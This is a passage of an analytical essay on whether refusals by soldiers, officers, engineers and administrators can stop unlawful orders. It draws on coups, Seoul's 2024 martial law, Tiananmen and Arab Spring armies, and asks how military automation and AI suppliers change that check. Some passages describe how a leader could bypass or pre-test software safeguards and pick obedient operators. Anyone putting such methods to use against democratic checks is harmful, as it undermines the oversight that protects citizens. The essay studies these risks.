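Gabon is a poor example. The coup took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as Forethought says, and French paratroopers put M'ba back in office within two days. Gabon's army also had only about 600 men, so 150 plotters was not such a small number, though some of them came from the police and gendarmerie. Ghana in 1966 supports the premise better, because about 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah. The plotters took power in all these examples, at least briefly, so the examples show that a small force can be enough but not how often small forces fail.

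Coups fail when the rest of the army steps in. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used data from many countries and 16 case studies to examine governments that balance the army with other armed organisations. She found that this balancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist. Soldiers who stand to lose from a coup may fight it even if the plotters have secured the capital.

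Automated units could favour either side in this contest. A plotter who was sure of one robot battalion could begin without approaching human officers, any of whom might betray him. The robots would also be immune to the kind of persuasion that dissolved Colonel Kutepov's force in Petrograd. But in Naunihal Singh's account, most of an army waits for a winner because soldiers are reluctant to fight fellow soldiers, and that reluctance may not extend to fighting robots. The premise about small forces of human troops therefore may not hold for robots.

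### People the machines still need

A robot battalion also needs people to keep it running. In late 2025, Ukrainian officers said that a single unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) with a machine gun had held a front-line position for 45 days (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*). "Only the UGV system was present at the position," said Mykola Zinkevych of the Third Army Corps. But somebody controlled it remotely, and it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times over the mission.

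If a different person did the work each time and each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of them refused would be 68 per cent. That figure overstates the protection, because the same few mechanics probably did the work throughout, and a mechanic who has reloaded the gun once is likely to do it again.

Timing limits the mechanics' power even more. A robot that has just come back from maintenance can operate for two days after every mechanic has walked out. The plotters in Gabon needed one night to arrest the president and seize the radio station. Mechanics could therefore make it hard to hold a country by force for months, but would have little influence over a coup that took a few hours unless they learned of it beforehand. They also don't see the machine's target, so they may first learn of an unlawful order from the news.

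Robots have begun to take over some of the supply work too. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that ground robots make up to 90 per cent of the deliveries in one Ukrainian regiment. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried an armed robot to the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held coast, where the robot landed and engaged targets. In earlier wars, drivers and boat crews would have done these jobs. People still have to load the vehicles, make the ammunition and build the robots, but they are further from the fighting and know less about how their work will be used.

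Automation also creates new posts, especially for the people who write and run the software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving that of AI. Defence contractors already sell command software that assigns tasks to drones automatically, and some have formed partnerships with leading AI companies. A government that depends on these firms needs the cooperation of civilian engineers, who can resign or refuse without facing a court-martial.

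Whether one person's refusal can stop an order depends on what that person would have to do. An engineer who refuses to build a feature can stop an order that requires it, perhaps years before anyone gives the order. Once the army has working software on its own machines, her refusal to update it may not matter for months. An administrator who controls access to the system has more immediate power, because a commander without an account cannot deploy the drones. But very few people hold such a position, so a president could easily identify and replace her.

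Suppose software has cut the posts needed for a strike to five but added ten technical ones. By the earlier arithmetic, the probability of stopping the order rises from 23 to 54 per cent if nobody can replace the technicians, but by only about a tenth of a percentage point if each technician has two stand-ins.

That conflicts with Forethought's own recommendation that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could subvert enough weapons to stage a coup. With several suppliers, if one company refuses to support an unlawful use of its system, as Anthropic refused to support fully autonomous drone swarms, the government can turn to a competitor. Having more suppliers therefore gives better protection against a disloyal company but weaker protection against a disloyal president. If each supplier provided a component that the others could not, the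 government would need all of them, but any one of them could then disable the force.

An army can also deliberately keep necessary posts. Forethought suggests leaving small groups of autonomous weapons under separate junior officers, so that a general could command many of them only through human subordinates. It also suggests requiring several people to approve orders to a large group. Both proposals restore some of the posts that automation removes. But 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority might remove such safeguards when they became inconvenient.

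### Military automation in late 2026

According to the Forethought report, the risks it describes depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of early 2025. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) challenges the broader expectation of automated warfare, arguing that commercial AI succeeds under favourable institutional conditions that may not exist in war, where complexity and uncertainty tend to hinder ambitious automation. That objection is stronger for a battle against a capable enemy than for repression at home. A government knows its own streets, holds records on its citizens and usually faces nobody who can jam its signals, so machines that perform poorly in battle might still work against a crowd in the capital.

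Ukraine's ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defence Ministry figures in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month* reported in the spring that 167 units were using them. The Third Army Corps aims to replace about a third of its front-line troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026, as Mint's *Unmanned frontline* reports, drawing on Reuters. People will remain essential for many tasks because of mobility limits and production constraints.

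Most of this automation has little to do with firing weapons. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, Bidochko writes, roughly 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and 2 per cent are combat. She concludes that the robots mainly take over labour and add little killing power. Ukraine is using them to spare soldiers' lives in a war of defence. People still operate the armed ones by remote control, so a Ukrainian commander who ordered one to fire on civilians would need someone to operate the gun.

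Bidochko reports that officers of the Third Army Corps described a shared real-time picture that lets a battle captain, the officer running an operation from the command post, coordinate units directly, without waiting for requests for approval to travel up and down the hierarchy. This saves time and may save lives under fire, but it also removes some of the approval steps at which someone could have refused.

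Operators have become easier to replace faster than they have disappeared. TechRadar's *UGVs are the new future of warfare* quotes Oleg Fedoryshyn, head of research and design at the robot maker DevDroid, who says an operator can sit in safety 50 kilometres from the robot and swap with a teammate. This is much better than a trench for a tired operator, but it also means that if an operator refuses an order, somebody else can take the controls without travelling to the front. An infantryman who refused to fire would leave a gap in the line until a replacement arrived, and the replacement could ask the infantryman's comrades what had happened.

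The machines are replaceable too. TechRadar reports that a Ukrainian ground robot costs about $30,000 on average, or $50,000 with a heavy machine gun, and that 10 to 15 per cent of those deployed are lost in battle, though many return to service after repairs. When one Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, his rescuers lost six robots before the seventh brought him back. Few commanders could have sent a seventh human team along that route, and by then the soldiers might have refused to go.

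## Refusals by people in key posts

A refusal that cannot stop an order may still delay it, sometimes long enough to make it fail. In Seoul in December 2024, officers helped delay a move against parliament until lawmakers had voted to end it. In 2003, an Israeli lieutenant stopped an air strike by withholding information until it was too late to use. In Beijing in 1989, a general refused outright to lead his troops against demonstrators, but they went without him.

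### Seoul, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a late-night television address, claiming the opposition parties contained "anti-state forces". The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly demanded it, so he needed to prevent a vote. Soldiers flew to parliament by helicopter while lawmakers, their staff and ordinary citizens barricaded the entrances, as Regan, Seo and Bae recount in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (2026).

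*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes who refused which orders that night. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *계엄 당일 “국회 한번 더 간다”···‘계엄군 헬기 교신’ 전문 입수* draws on the helicopters' radio log. OhmyNews reports the trial court's findings in *젊은 군인의 양심, 3성 장군의 몰락*, which quotes the judgment at length, and in *법원은 '의원 끌어내기' 인정했는데... 이진우 "그런 지시 없었다"*. Together, these sources give this timeline.

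| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, tells Colonel Cho Sung-hyun to assemble troops |
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:46 | Colonel Kim Moon-sang first refuses to let the helicopters into Seoul's airspace |
| 22:59 | The command tells the helicopters to wait outside the city |
| 23:11 | The helicopters get clearance |
| 23:40 | The first helicopters reach parliament |
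| 00:42 | Lee orders Cho to drag the lawmakers out |
| 00:54 | Helicopters leave a base at Icheon with more troops |
| 01:02 | All 190 lawmakers present vote to end martial law |
| 01:14 | The second load of troops lands at parliament |

The helicopters needed Colonel Kim's approval to cross the city. He refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. Won and The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* credit him with a delay of about 40 minutes, but the delay was probably shorter, judging by the radio log. The crews began preparing for take-off only at 22:55, and they waited near the city for about 12 minutes before they got clearance. Clearance came only 25 minutes after Kim's first refusal.

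According to Won, Kim's job was to ask what a flight was for, and he withheld approval when he got no clear answer, without having to decide whether martial law was legal. A routine check, if taken seriously, can therefore obstruct an unlawful order before anyone has recognised it as such.

Colonel Cho at first obeyed Lee and assembled his troops before the declaration. Won writes that when the order came to bring out the lawmakers, Cho sensed it was wrong and refused, telling his troops to wait short of the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where parliament stands. Lee denied giving that order when he testified at Yoon's appeal in August 2026. He said he had told Cho to pull "people" out and had meant civilians who were climbing the fence. Lee is on trial himself, so he has an interest in that version.

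The trial court had good evidence of what Yoon ordered, because Lee had taken the calls in a car with his aide and his driver. The court found that Yoon told Lee to have four soldiers carry out each lawmaker, and later to break down the door even if they had to shoot. The aide and the driver both testified that they heard the talk of shooting. At first, neither had told investigators about the calls because they feared the consequences. The aide, Captain Oh Sang-bae, changed his mind after Yoon's side claimed that the president had never mentioned arrests. If a president sends his orders through software, no aide or driver will overhear them, and the only record may be a log that his staff control.

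Military lawyers objected too, although commanders can overrule them. Colonel Yoon Bi-na and the six other members of her legal office opposed an order to seize the election commission's servers, because nobody had specified a crime. At the Army's 1st Corps, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young advised that the declaration was unconstitutional and that an order to set up a joint command room with the police was therefore illegal. Won reports that the 1st Corps then sent no troops, while other corps did.

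Counterintelligence soldiers went to the election commission despite the lawyers' objections, but they apparently did little there. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* reports an opposition lawmaker's claim that the soldiers stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store until parliament voted. He also said a commander had beaten a major who objected and forced him onto the bus. The details are uncertain because the lawmaker was passing on what others had told him, less than a week after the events and while his party was trying to remove Yoon.

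Other delays are hard to classify. When the helicopters returned to Icheon for more troops, a pilot asked whether the soldiers had boarded and was told that they were not even approaching the helicopters. The soldiers may have been reluctant, or nobody may have told them where to go.

### The units that obeyed

The 1st Airborne Brigade sent 269 soldiers to parliament. Its commander is accused of passing on an order to drag out the lawmakers even if that meant breaking down doors. The commander of the 707th Special Mission Group flew in with his men, who broke windows to enter the building. A counterintelligence officer allegedly sent teams to arrest politicians, three of whom were priorities. These three officers and three others went on trial in a civilian court in April 2026. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘이재명 체포’ ‘의원 끄집어내’ 전파한 계엄군 지휘부 “명령 따랐을 뿐”* reports that all six denied the charges and said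 they had followed orders without knowing the purpose. The counterintelligence officer's lawyers added that refusing would have been a crime.

Even these units seem to have held back. The Diplomat describes a commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade who kept live ammunition from his troops and told them to avoid contact with civilians. Won notes that no soldier fired at a citizen that night. The 707th's commander claims that he twice refused orders to push further in. Such claims need checking, because anyone who took part in a failed coup has a reason to say they resisted it.

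Partial refusal gave little protection in court. Cho Ji-ho, the national police chief, sent officers to parliament but did not help arrest the lawmakers or trace the people on Yoon's list. He received 12 years in prison.

The refusals were only one of several reasons the plan failed. By 00:32 Lee was telling Yoon that troops had reached the main building but could get no further. The barricades and the crowd kept them out of the chamber, and the hasty planning contributed. According to the judgment, Yoon called Lee at 01:13 and complained that he had wanted to move the troops before the declaration but that "everyone" had objected. If so, those objections may have given parliament more time than Colonel Kim did, since soldiers already inside the building could have locked the lawmakers out.

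### Verdicts and a change in the law

On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that his crime was sending armed forces to stop parliament from working, and that an illegal declaration of martial law would not have been enough for a conviction. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* lists the other sentences, which range from three years for the head of parliament's security guard to 30 for Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister. The court acquitted two defendants because prosecutors had not proved that they knew of the plan's unconstitutional purpose. An operator who saw only part of a plan could use the same defence.

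None of these convictions is final. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). Yoon also has a separate, final seven-year sentence for offences including bypassing cabinet members and using presidential guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

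A third case concerns drones that Yoon sent over North Korea in the autumn of 2024 to provoke a crisis that would justify martial law. On 4 December 2026 an appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다"* adds that the flights went ahead although the Joint Chiefs of Staff had urged caution. The court also found that the defence minister had told the Joint Chiefs' head of operations that, the next time North Korea sent balloons carrying rubbish, he should recommend immediate military action without first reporting to the chairman. The minister was arranging to bypass the chairman, who might have said no.

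South Korean law has changed only slightly since then. Article 25 of the law on military service still requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. The National Human Rights Commission argues that Supreme Court precedent already excludes illegal orders from that duty and that the statute should make this explicit, according to 오's *인권위 "군인의 복종, 부당한 명령은 거부할 수 있어야"*. In May 2026 parliament passed an amendment that makes training in the constitution and related laws compulsory for troops, as Asia Today's *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다* reports, but the amendment did not create a right to refuse.

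South Korea's defence ministry has changed its position on whether soldiers should have a right to refuse unlawful orders. The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders* reports that in November 2025 the ministry proposed letting soldiers refuse clearly illegal orders without penalty. Its February proposal referred to raising objections. By June it was considering a procedure in which soldiers would object first and could refuse only in certain cases. Opposition lawmakers feared that a broader right would disrupt the chain of command.

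An objection procedure could be useful even if the objector loses, because it takes time. But its usefulness depends largely on who hears the objection. If Colonel Cho had been required to take his objection to Lee, he would have been appealing to the man who gave the order. The ministry is considering leaving the details to a presidential decree, which would let a president write the rules for challenging his own orders.

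### Beijing, May 1989

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded China's 38th Group Army while students and workers occupied Tiananmen Square. A video of his court-martial surfaced in November 2025. It runs six hours and gives the trial date as 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025). Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) provides a condensed English transcript.

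Xu, who had kidney stones, left hospital on 18 May 1989 to receive an order at the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. The Central Military Commission, which commands the Chinese armed forces, ordered him to send 15,000 armed soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by 20 May to enforce martial law.

Xu first asked what "other weapons" meant, and a superior told him heavy machine guns. He then said that this was a mass political movement that needed a political solution, and that the police should be enough if force was necessary. If the leadership insisted on using the army, he said, it could keep the troops in the suburbs as a deterrent. In combat the battle lines were clear, he said, but here good and bad people were mixed together. He warned that whoever carried out the order might become a "sinner of history". When his superiors pressed him, he replied that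 they had the power to appoint and dismiss him.

Prosecution witnesses claimed that Xu had also objected on constitutional grounds, saying that such an order should come from the state and not from the Communist Party. Xu denied this and said he had only suggested that the leading party, government and military bodies discuss the matter, and that the National People's Congress, China's parliament, could discuss it too. On his own account, then, he refused mainly because he feared bloodshed.

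Xu also refused only for himself. He told the court that the army as a unit should carry out the order but that he was unwilling to take part. His superiors insisted that he pass the order on, so he telephoned Wang Fuyi, the army's political commissar. According to Wang, Xu passed on the order, said he could not command the operation, and left the others to decide who would.

At the trial, Xu's best argument for leniency was this call, which showed that he had conveyed the order and had not obstructed his troops. But the call also ensured that his refusal would not stop the troops. His superiors had two days to find another commander, and they did. On the night of 3 June, the 38th Group Army advanced on the square from the west, shooting at the crowds in its way and killing many civilians. Xu received a five-year prison sentence.

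News of Xu's refusal got out. Prosecutors read out in court foreign press reports and leaflets from the square that called him a hero of democracy, and complained that he had encouraged the protesters and made the soldiers' task harder. But his refusal did not lead to a general refusal among commanders. The leadership could draw on other armies, and an officer who learned that Xu had refused would soon also have learned that Xu's army was going in anyway.

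### An Israeli lieutenant and a building in Nablus

In January 2003, after two suicide bombings killed 23 people in Tel Aviv, the Israeli army planned to bomb an office of the Palestinian party Fatah in the West Bank city of Nablus. It asked Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, for the intelligence it needed, but an officer known publicly only as Lieutenant A withheld it. *Israeli officer tried for sabotaging raid* (McGreal, 2003) gives the fullest account, based largely on what the lieutenant's colleagues told the newspaper Ma'ariv.

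The form of the request made the officer suspicious. Intelligence officers were usually asked to find particular people the army wanted to attack. This time he was asked to identify a building and estimate how many people would be inside. He concluded that the aim was to kill whoever happened to be there. The army abandoned the raid for lack of intelligence.

Israel National News gives a less sympathetic account, in which the army was choosing strategic targets for retaliation and the lieutenant handed over the information too late for a strike. The two accounts of what he did can both be true if he delayed until the opportunity had passed, but they disagree about whether the strike was meant to kill civilians. The judge advocate general, the army's senior lawyer, opened an inquiry into whether the order was legal, but neither account gives the result.

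The unit's commander rejected the lieutenant's argument that the order was illegal and moved him from intelligence work to an administrative job. The offence usually led to prison, and McGreal attributes the milder punishment to support for the lieutenant among junior officers. "You do not have to be the triggerman to be guilty of a crime," one of them said. The unit's commanders answered that intelligence officers supply information and combat units decide how to use it. If both sides acted on that principle, the intelligence officers would leave it to the pilots to judge whether a target was proper, and the pilots would trust that the intelligence officers had already done so.

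Senior officers said he should have taken his concerns to a superior. This would have been more accountable, since a lieutenant who secretly withholds intelligence can also block a lawful strike by mistake. But somebody else would then probably have supplied the information in time.

The same request might not arouse suspicion today, because software that estimates civilian harm would show how many people are in the building for every proposed target.

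Dissent in Unit 8200 became public in 2014, when 43 reservists wrote to the prime minister and the army's leaders that they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians. The Los Angeles Times' *Israeli intelligence reservists decry treatment of Palestinians* reports that they objected to mass surveillance of innocent people and to using the information to turn Palestinians against one another. They limited their refusal to assignments in the Palestinian territories. Other reservists from the unit published a reply within hours, saying that political refusal had no place in the army.

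The letter was open and collective, in line with threshold models, but it did not interrupt a particular operation, and the army had time to give the work to others. The signatories hoped to persuade the public and their fellow soldiers, whereas the lieutenant only needed to withhold one file long enough to interrupt an operation.

### When delay is enough

A refusal that only delays an order can still defeat it if the order has a deadline. During the delay, an institution with the power to cancel the order may do so, or the target may no longer be there, for instance because the people in a building have gone home.

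| | Kim Moon-sang | Xu Qinxian | Lieutenant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Entry to Seoul's airspace | An army | Information about a building |
| Refused by | Withholding approval | Saying no, two days ahead | Silently holding back the information |
| Time gained | 12 to 25 minutes by the radio log | Little or none | Enough for the chance to pass |
| Deadline | Parliament's vote | None that the leadership had to respect | The planned time of the strike |
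| Outcome | Troops arrived late | The army went in | No strike |

The lieutenant's refusal was the one that mattered, even though he commanded almost nobody, because nobody else supplied in time what he withheld. The general commanded thousands of soldiers, but his superiors could fill his post.

In Seoul, 155 minutes passed between the declaration and the vote. The first helicopters arrived after 73 minutes, leaving their soldiers 82 minutes to reach the chamber. Every delay along their route used up some of the 155 minutes, so several people could each slow the soldiers by a few minutes without any of them blocking the order outright.

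Delays add up in this way only along a single route. Suppose a leader sends three units to parliament by different routes, and they need 60, 90 and 120 minutes to get there. If an officer delays the fastest unit by 40 minutes, it arrives after 100 minutes, but the second unit arrives after 90, so parliament gains only 30 minutes. Colonel Cho's decision to stop at the bridge in Seoul therefore mattered partly because it slowed a different route from the one Kim had slowed.

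The vote also depended on people to enforce it. At 01:13, after it had passed, Yoon told Lee to keep going and said that he could declare martial law a second or third time. But the vote had given officers a lawful reason to stop. Because the country had been following events at parliament live on television, they could also assume that other officers had seen the same thing, which is close to common knowledge. The Korea Times relays an account that one head of department withdrew all his people from a joint task force straight after the vote without informing their commander. Yoon backed down within six hours of his declaration.

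There was far more time in Beijing in 1989. Crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city, and about two weeks passed before the killing. Some members of the standing committee of the National People's Congress sought an emergency session to review martial law, but the party leadership controlled whether the committee met, and it did not meet until after the killing. If another general had stalled for days, the delay would still not have given anyone the power to cancel the order.

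Xu's open refusal on 18 May also had a drawback, because it let his superiors know that they needed a new commander before the troops moved. If he had agreed and then complained about fuel, maps and his kidney stones, he might have delayed his army for longer. But a silent refusal would not have given other officers an example to follow.

### A thought experiment: software at the airspace desk

Suppose software had handled the request to enter Seoul's airspace. Everything that follows is invented, except for the times and the officers' statements.

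In the simplest version, the program checks whether the flight comes from an authorised unit and carries a valid priority code. The crews described their flight as an "emergency mission", so the program clears them within seconds. If this saves the 12 minutes in the radio log and everything else moves up by the same amount, the first soldiers land at about 23:28. The second load lands at 01:02, while the lawmakers are voting. If Kim's delay was really 40 minutes, the second load lands at 00:34, almost half an hour before the vote. More soldiers would then have faced the barricades, which might still have held.

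A stricter program could require a purpose, as Kim did, and reject any request that left the field blank. Somebody would then select "counter-terrorism" from a menu, and the program would accept the entry. The person selecting it might even believe that was the purpose. Lawyers for the commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade said he thought he was responding to a threat comparable to terrorism. But Kim could have asked what the threat was, and why the command responsible for defending the capital had not heard of it.

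Software could also be harder to pressure than Kim. Suppose it bars armed flights to parliament unless the speaker of the National Assembly consents. It would reject the thirtieth request as readily as the first, because neither career risk nor an angry general would affect it. The president's staff would then need someone who could change the rule, so the administrator with that power would hold the key post.

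But they could find out about the rule in advance. The defence minister was preparing Lee for the operation two days before the declaration. In that time he could have had somebody submit a test request, seen the program reject it, and ordered the rule changed under the pretext of an exercise. He could not have tested Kim this way, because asking him whether he would let armed helicopters fly to parliament would have given away the plan.

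## Divided loyalties within a force

A force has divided loyalties when its members differ in whom or what they feel bound to. A leader who can choose which members receive an unlawful order may then get it carried out even if most of the force would have refused. Before martial law in December 2024, South Korea's defence minister could not safely ask Colonel Kim Moon-sang whether he would cooperate, but he could give the main tasks to officers he already trusted.

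### What soldiers are loyal to

Calling a soldier loyal means little without saying what the soldier is loyal to. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution. Enlisted troops swear this too, but they also swear to obey the president's orders. From August 1934, German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Adolf Hitler by name. A pilot who kept the American officers' oath might have to refuse the strike on the party office, but if she had sworn unconditional obedience to her president, her oath would require her to fly it.

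| The pilot is loyal to | Reason to fly | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | He wants the building destroyed | He has betrayed her |
| A party | The building belongs to its rivals | The building belongs to her own party |
| An ethnic or religious group | The people inside belong to another group | The people inside belong to hers |
| Her unit | The rest of the squadron is flying | The rest of the squadron has refused |
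| The military profession | The order came from her superior in the proper form | Attacking a political party is not a soldier's job |
| The constitution | She believes the order is lawful | She recognises that it is not |

Most soldiers have several of these loyalties, and neither they nor their commanders may know which is strongest until two of them conflict. A pilot from the president's home region who also believes in the constitution could serve for twenty years without having to choose between the two. Only loyalty to the constitution, and to some extent to the profession, gives her a reason to refuse an order because it is unlawful. Her other loyalties might happen to lead her to refuse the same order, but they could just as easily lead her to obey it.

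### Choosing who receives the order

The 100 operators have thresholds from 0 to 99, and each refuses once that many others have. If the leader gives all of them the order, all 100 refuse. If he gives it only to the 30 with thresholds from 70 to 99, all 30 obey, because even the operator with the lowest threshold would refuse only after 70 others had, and only 30 people received the order.

That crew makes careful selection look more important than it is, because 30 people chosen from it at random would also seldom produce more than one refusal. The sturdier crew, whose thresholds average 25 with a standard deviation of 15, is a better test. About five of its members would refuse alone, so a random 30 would include at least one of them about 84 per cent of the time. The 30 members with the highest thresholds would each refuse only after about 33 or more others had, so none of them would refuse.

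A force's average willingness to refuse is an even poorer guide to whether an order will be carried out when the leader chooses who receives it. If 95 per cent of a force of 100,000 would refuse to bomb a political party's office, 5,000 people would still do it, and the strike would take perhaps 60. The other 95,000 could stop it only if they learned of it and acted against their colleagues, which is much harder than declining to take part.

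A leader seldom knows each soldier's threshold for refusing an order, but he may not need to, because rulers have often put soldiers with similar loyalties in the same units.

### Rival forces

A ruler who fears his army can build a second force under a separate command, such as a presidential guard or heavily armed police. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. De Bruin found that it makes coups more likely to fail, but it is not associated with fewer attempts, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état*.

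For a later book, De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news reports to describe the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, as she explains in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions*. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* reports that she found more coup attempts when rulers created new rival forces, and that these forces can cause discontent in the regular army. The book's reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, had studied the question separately and was also "unimpressed" by how well rival forces prevent coups.

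Rival forces can also hurt a ruler who faces a popular uprising. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) reviews studies by Dahl and Lutscher, who found that counterbalancing makes soldiers more likely to defect to the opposition. It frustrates the regular troops and makes them harder to supervise. Lutscher found the risk of defection lowest at a medium level of counterbalancing, where the forces check one another most effectively.

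Dworschak distinguishes forces divided to prevent coups from forces divided by task. India, for example, has heavy units for a war with Pakistan and lighter ones for fighting insurgents. Forces divided by task had fewer defections, which Dworschak attributes to better training and equipment. Soldiers who expect to defeat an uprising have less reason to join it. A democracy could therefore create a specialised riot force for ordinary reasons, and that force could stay obedient if a later leader misused it.

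Defection in these studies means joining the opposition, which is a much larger step than refusing an order. A soldier who stays in barracks would not count as a defector, so the results are only indirect evidence about refusal.

### Ethnic selection, pay and purges

A ruler can also fill an army with people who have a reason to support him. *Unpacking “Stacking”* defines stacking as recruiting or promoting too many members of certain social groups, and extends the idea from ethnic to political identity. Stacking can divide an army along the same lines as the country's conflicts. When Iraqis rose against Saddam Hussein in 1991, many Kurdish units in the north and a number of Shia units in the south defected, while most Sunni units stayed loyal to Saddam, who was also Sunni.

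Studies summarised by Allen find that ethnic stacking protects regimes against coups. Early comparisons between countries had found no consistent link between ethnicity and coups. In *The ethnic army and the state*, Harkness (2016) argues that African leaders risk coups when they try to build ethnic armies or dismantle those of their predecessors, because the officers who stand to lose resist. Her university announced a dataset covering 70 years of African military recruitment under the title *Ethnic stacking keeps dictators in power*. Both results can be true if building an ethnic army is dangerous but having one protects the ruler.

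*Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (McLauchlin, 2010) explains why shared identity can hold an army together better than pay. An officer who serves for the rewards has to keep judging whether the ruler will last. Suppose he gains 10 by staying loyal to a ruler who survives, loses 20 by staying loyal to one who falls, and gets 0 if he defects. He will stay only if he thinks the ruler has more than a two in three chance of surviving. If a rebellion lowers his estimate to 60 per cent, he defects. His defection makes the ruler look weaker to the next officer, so officers who expect the army to collapse can cause the collapse by defecting.

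An officer from the ruler's own ethnic group may face a different choice, because the rebels might punish him whatever he does. Defecting then gets him 0 if the ruler survives and −20 if the ruler falls. He therefore gains nothing by defecting, however weak the ruler looks. The numbers are invented, but they match McLauchlin's prediction that a rebellion by an excluded group may cause defections among soldiers from that group but not among the favoured group. He illustrates the contrast with rebellions in Iran, where the shah's army collapsed in 1979, and in Syria and Jordan, where the favoured groups stayed loyal.

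Rulers also remove people they distrust. After the failed Turkish coup of 2016, President Erdoğan purged members of the military and the public service. A purge can prevent a cascade of refusals by removing the people who would have refused first, but it can also create enemies. Idi Amin, who took power in Uganda in 1971, massacred Acholi and Langi soldiers and filled the army with other groups. He faced at least seven coup attempts before Tanzania overthrew him.

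### The Arab uprisings of 2011

In 2011, large and initially peaceful crowds in several Arab countries demanded that their rulers step down, and the armies responded very differently. Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, identifies ten factors that might affect whether soldiers mutiny and argues that the two most important are whether the troops benefit from the regime and whether they think it will survive. They judge its chances partly by whether foreign governments back the opposition or send troops to support the ruler. Even badly treated soldiers are unlikely to defect if they expect the ruler to win.

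Nepstad compared Egypt, Bahrain and Syria. Tunisia, where the uprisings began, is a useful fourth case.

| | What soldiers had to gain or lose | What the army did |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Little, because the president favoured the police | Sided with the protesters |
| Egypt | Business interests that the president's son threatened | Sided with the protesters |
| Bahrain | The privileges of a Sunni force under a Sunni royal family | Stayed loyal |
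| Syria | High posts for many Alawite officers, little for Sunni conscripts | Split |

Egypt's army abandoned Hosni Mubarak even though he had enriched it for decades, but the case may still fit Nepstad's argument. Nepstad (2016) notes that Mubarak's son Gamal threatened the army's assets. If the generals expected Gamal to succeed his father, past favours gave them little reason to save the regime. On 31 January 2011 the army announced that it would not use force against the people, and Mubarak resigned eleven days later.

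The Egyptian generals who spared the crowds in 2011 were protecting the army more than the constitution, so their restraint was poor evidence that they would respect the law later. In 2013 the army deposed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president. Six weeks later the police, with the army's support, killed more than 800 of his supporters in one day in Cairo.

In Bahrain, both of Nepstad's factors helped the king. About 70 per cent of the population was Shia, but the royal family was Sunni and favoured Sunnis, and the army had recruited very few Shia. Saudi Arabia then sent 1,000 troops and the United Arab Emirates sent 500 police, so Bahraini soldiers could see that the king was unlikely to fall.

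In Syria, President Bashar al-Assad belonged to the Alawite minority, which dominated the senior officer corps, while most conscripts were Sunni. Thousands of soldiers deserted or joined the rebels. Assad relied heavily on trusted formations such as the Fourth Armoured Division, which his brother Maher effectively led. This resembles giving the order only to the 30 operators with the highest thresholds, except that Assad selected units rather than individuals.

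Derek Lutterbeck, another scholar of Arab armies, ranks the causes differently from Nepstad. In his survey, rulers bound armies to themselves most strongly by appointing relatives and members of their own ethnic or religious group, as in Syria. Where rulers had tried to control the army with material benefits or rival forces, as in Tunisia and Egypt, it declined to suppress the uprising. The disagreement is hard to settle because the favoured groups in Syria and Bahrain also received the best posts and pay. An Alawite general who stays loyal may be protecting his community, his income or both.

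Tunisia's own history is a useful comparison because more of the circumstances stay constant. Under President Habib Bourguiba, the army was professional, well funded and trained for its own tasks, according to Dworschak. Its soldiers resented having to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but there were no reports of insubordination. Under his successor, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, the police grew at the army's expense, and in 2011 the army sided with the protesters. The army's professional tradition had survived, so it alone cannot explain why the army obeyed Bourguiba but abandoned Ben Ali. The change fits Nepstad's emphasis on benefits, although the 2011 protests were also larger.

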